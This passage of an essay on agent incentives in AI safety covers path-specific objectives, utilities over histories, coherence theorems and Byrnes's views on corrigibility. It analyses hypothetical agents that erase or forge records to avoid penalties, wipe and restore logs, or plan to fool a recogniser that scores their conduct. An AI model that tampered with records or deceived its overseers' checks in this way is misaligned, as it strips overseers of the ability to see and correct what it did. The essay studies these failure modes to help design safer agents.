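| Move and erase | 9 | 9 |

The method has turned the utility that penalises records into the blind one. The agent no longer erases anything, but it kills everyone, because the record was its only reason not to kill them. If the default were that the record exists, all three scores in the right-hand column would be 100 lower and their order would be the same.

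A designer could apply the method only to the later decision about erasing, with "leave the record alone" as the default. After moving, the agent would then calculate as if the record will remain, scoring −90 if it leaves the record and −91 if it erases it. Before moving, the agent foresees that it won't erase the record, so it compares −90 for moving with 0 for staying, and stays. This works if the designer can separate actions that make a record from actions that tamper with it. Moving with the recorder switched off does both at once, and the agent still scores 9 by doing it.

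An agent that is indifferent to a record has no reason to keep it, so it will delete an old log to free storage worth 1. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* acknowledges this general limit. Its method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it.

Farquhar and his co-authors tested the method on simulated systems that recommended articles to users, with the users' preferences as the delicate part. The method slowed the drift in those preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

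The designer also needs a causal diagram, at least a partial view of the delicate variable Z, and a way to estimate what Z would have been. To make this estimate, she can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its present value. She generally can't determine the right score from experiments alone when effects last more than one step, because the score combines the results of one action with the value Z would have had after another. She can determine it with an accurate simulation.

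### What a utility over histories fails to rule out

Of these remedies, valuing true histories comes closest to what the designer wants. But an agent can have a utility over histories and still behave in any way at all. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, popularised a simple construction that shows this. Take any policy, and for each action a after each history h, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

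If a utility gives 1 for each step at which the agent follows a given policy, that policy is optimal, because no policy can get more than 1 per step. For example, the policy "steal every day and burn the roll every night" is optimal for the utility that gives 1 for each theft by day and each burning by night. If the agent's actions can end its run early, the utility must give nothing after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the agent might get a higher total by departing from the policy and lasting longer.

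According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent might have a utility function that ranks that history highest. Byrnes describes a customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. The customer seems to be wasting money, but might not care about pizza and might just enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. In another AI Impacts article, an imagined airline boasts that it has money-pumped a passenger, but the passenger isn't worried.

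A designer who knows only that her agent has a utility over true histories can't conclude that it will behave honestly. She has to know which histories it values. She also can't expect the agent to correct dishonest behaviour as an inconsistency, since the behaviour may be fully consistent.

Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem shows that goals over final states rule out some behaviour. In their model, each action leads to a definite next state, the agent chooses its action based on the current state and the time, and only the final state has value.

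Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can move between them at every step. Its policy is always to stay where it is.

1. In A, the agent could go to B but stays. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B.
2. In B, it could go to A but stays. So B must be worth at least as much as A.
3. The two states are therefore equally good, and the agent's goal doesn't distinguish between any final states.

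With more states, each pair of conflicting choices gives another equation between the values of final states. If these equations link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a goal that values every final state equally. If some final states remain unlinked, the policy is also optimal for some other goal over final states. Under a utility over histories, by contrast, always staying can be the only optimal policy, for example if every move subtracts 1 from the utility.

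The same proof applies to a record. Let A be the shop with a theft on its record and B the same shop with a clean record, and suppose the agent can erase or forge the entry at no loss. If a goal over final states makes it optimal always to leave the record alone, that goal must value A and B equally. If erasing and forging each lose 1 instead, the two values can differ by at most 1. The theorem therefore also rules out behaviour that a designer would want.

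The agent in this model has no memory except the state. An agent with a separate memory could make different choices in the same state depending on its past, and those choices would look inconsistent to someone who saw only the state. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. If it doesn't, it may have a reason to record information in part of the state, and the proof no longer works as it stands.

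### Caring about both

Byrnes argues that an agent can have preferences about future states and about other things too. He points out that people have both kinds of preferences and have still invented rocket engines.

*Consequentialism and corrigibility* gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips but lets people switch it off. It scores each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The idea about paperclips concerns only a future state. The idea about control also concerns what happens along the way, since a plan that took power from people and returned it much later would violate it, though the same plan would satisfy "the humans will eventually wind up in control". Similarly, an agent that only wants its log to be complete on Friday could wipe it on Monday and restore it on Thursday, but this would violate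 the goal of an agent that wants the log to remain complete.

In the two-worlds case, a mixture of this kind could keep the utility's penalty for a record in the final state and add a penalty T for the act of erasing. Staying then scores 0, moving without erasing scores −90, and moving and erasing scores 9 − T. With T = 15, moving and erasing scores −6, so the agent stays. Erasing removes the penalty for the record but not T, provided the utility applies to what the agent actually does.

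To apply this charge, the agent only needs to understand what it is doing now, not remember earlier events. But if the gain from moving is large enough to outweigh the charge for the record, T can't keep the agent in w1. If w2 were worth 1,000, moving without erasing would score 900, so the agent would move whatever T was. A T above 99 would only stop it from erasing the record afterwards.

One reader objected that if designers use a recogniser to score good conduct, an agent that plans well will plan to fool it. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges each plan by what she understands it would do to the forest, so she would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had saved it.

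He concedes that Sally and her colleague Ahmed may mean slightly different things by "saving the rainforest" and might disagree about unusual cases. He suggests that a machine could detect when a plan stretches the machine's ideas too far, then rate the plan lower or ask people what they meant, but he considers this a hard, open problem. Two agents that want to keep their records intact could likewise disagree about whether replacing a year of entries with a summary counts as erasing them.

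Another suggestion in the discussion was to treat good conduct as a limit on the available actions, as in a board-game program that can't make an illegal move. That works for rules simple enough to program in advance. Designers can remove a "delete" command, but they would also have to anticipate that an agent could lose a record by letting a disk fail.
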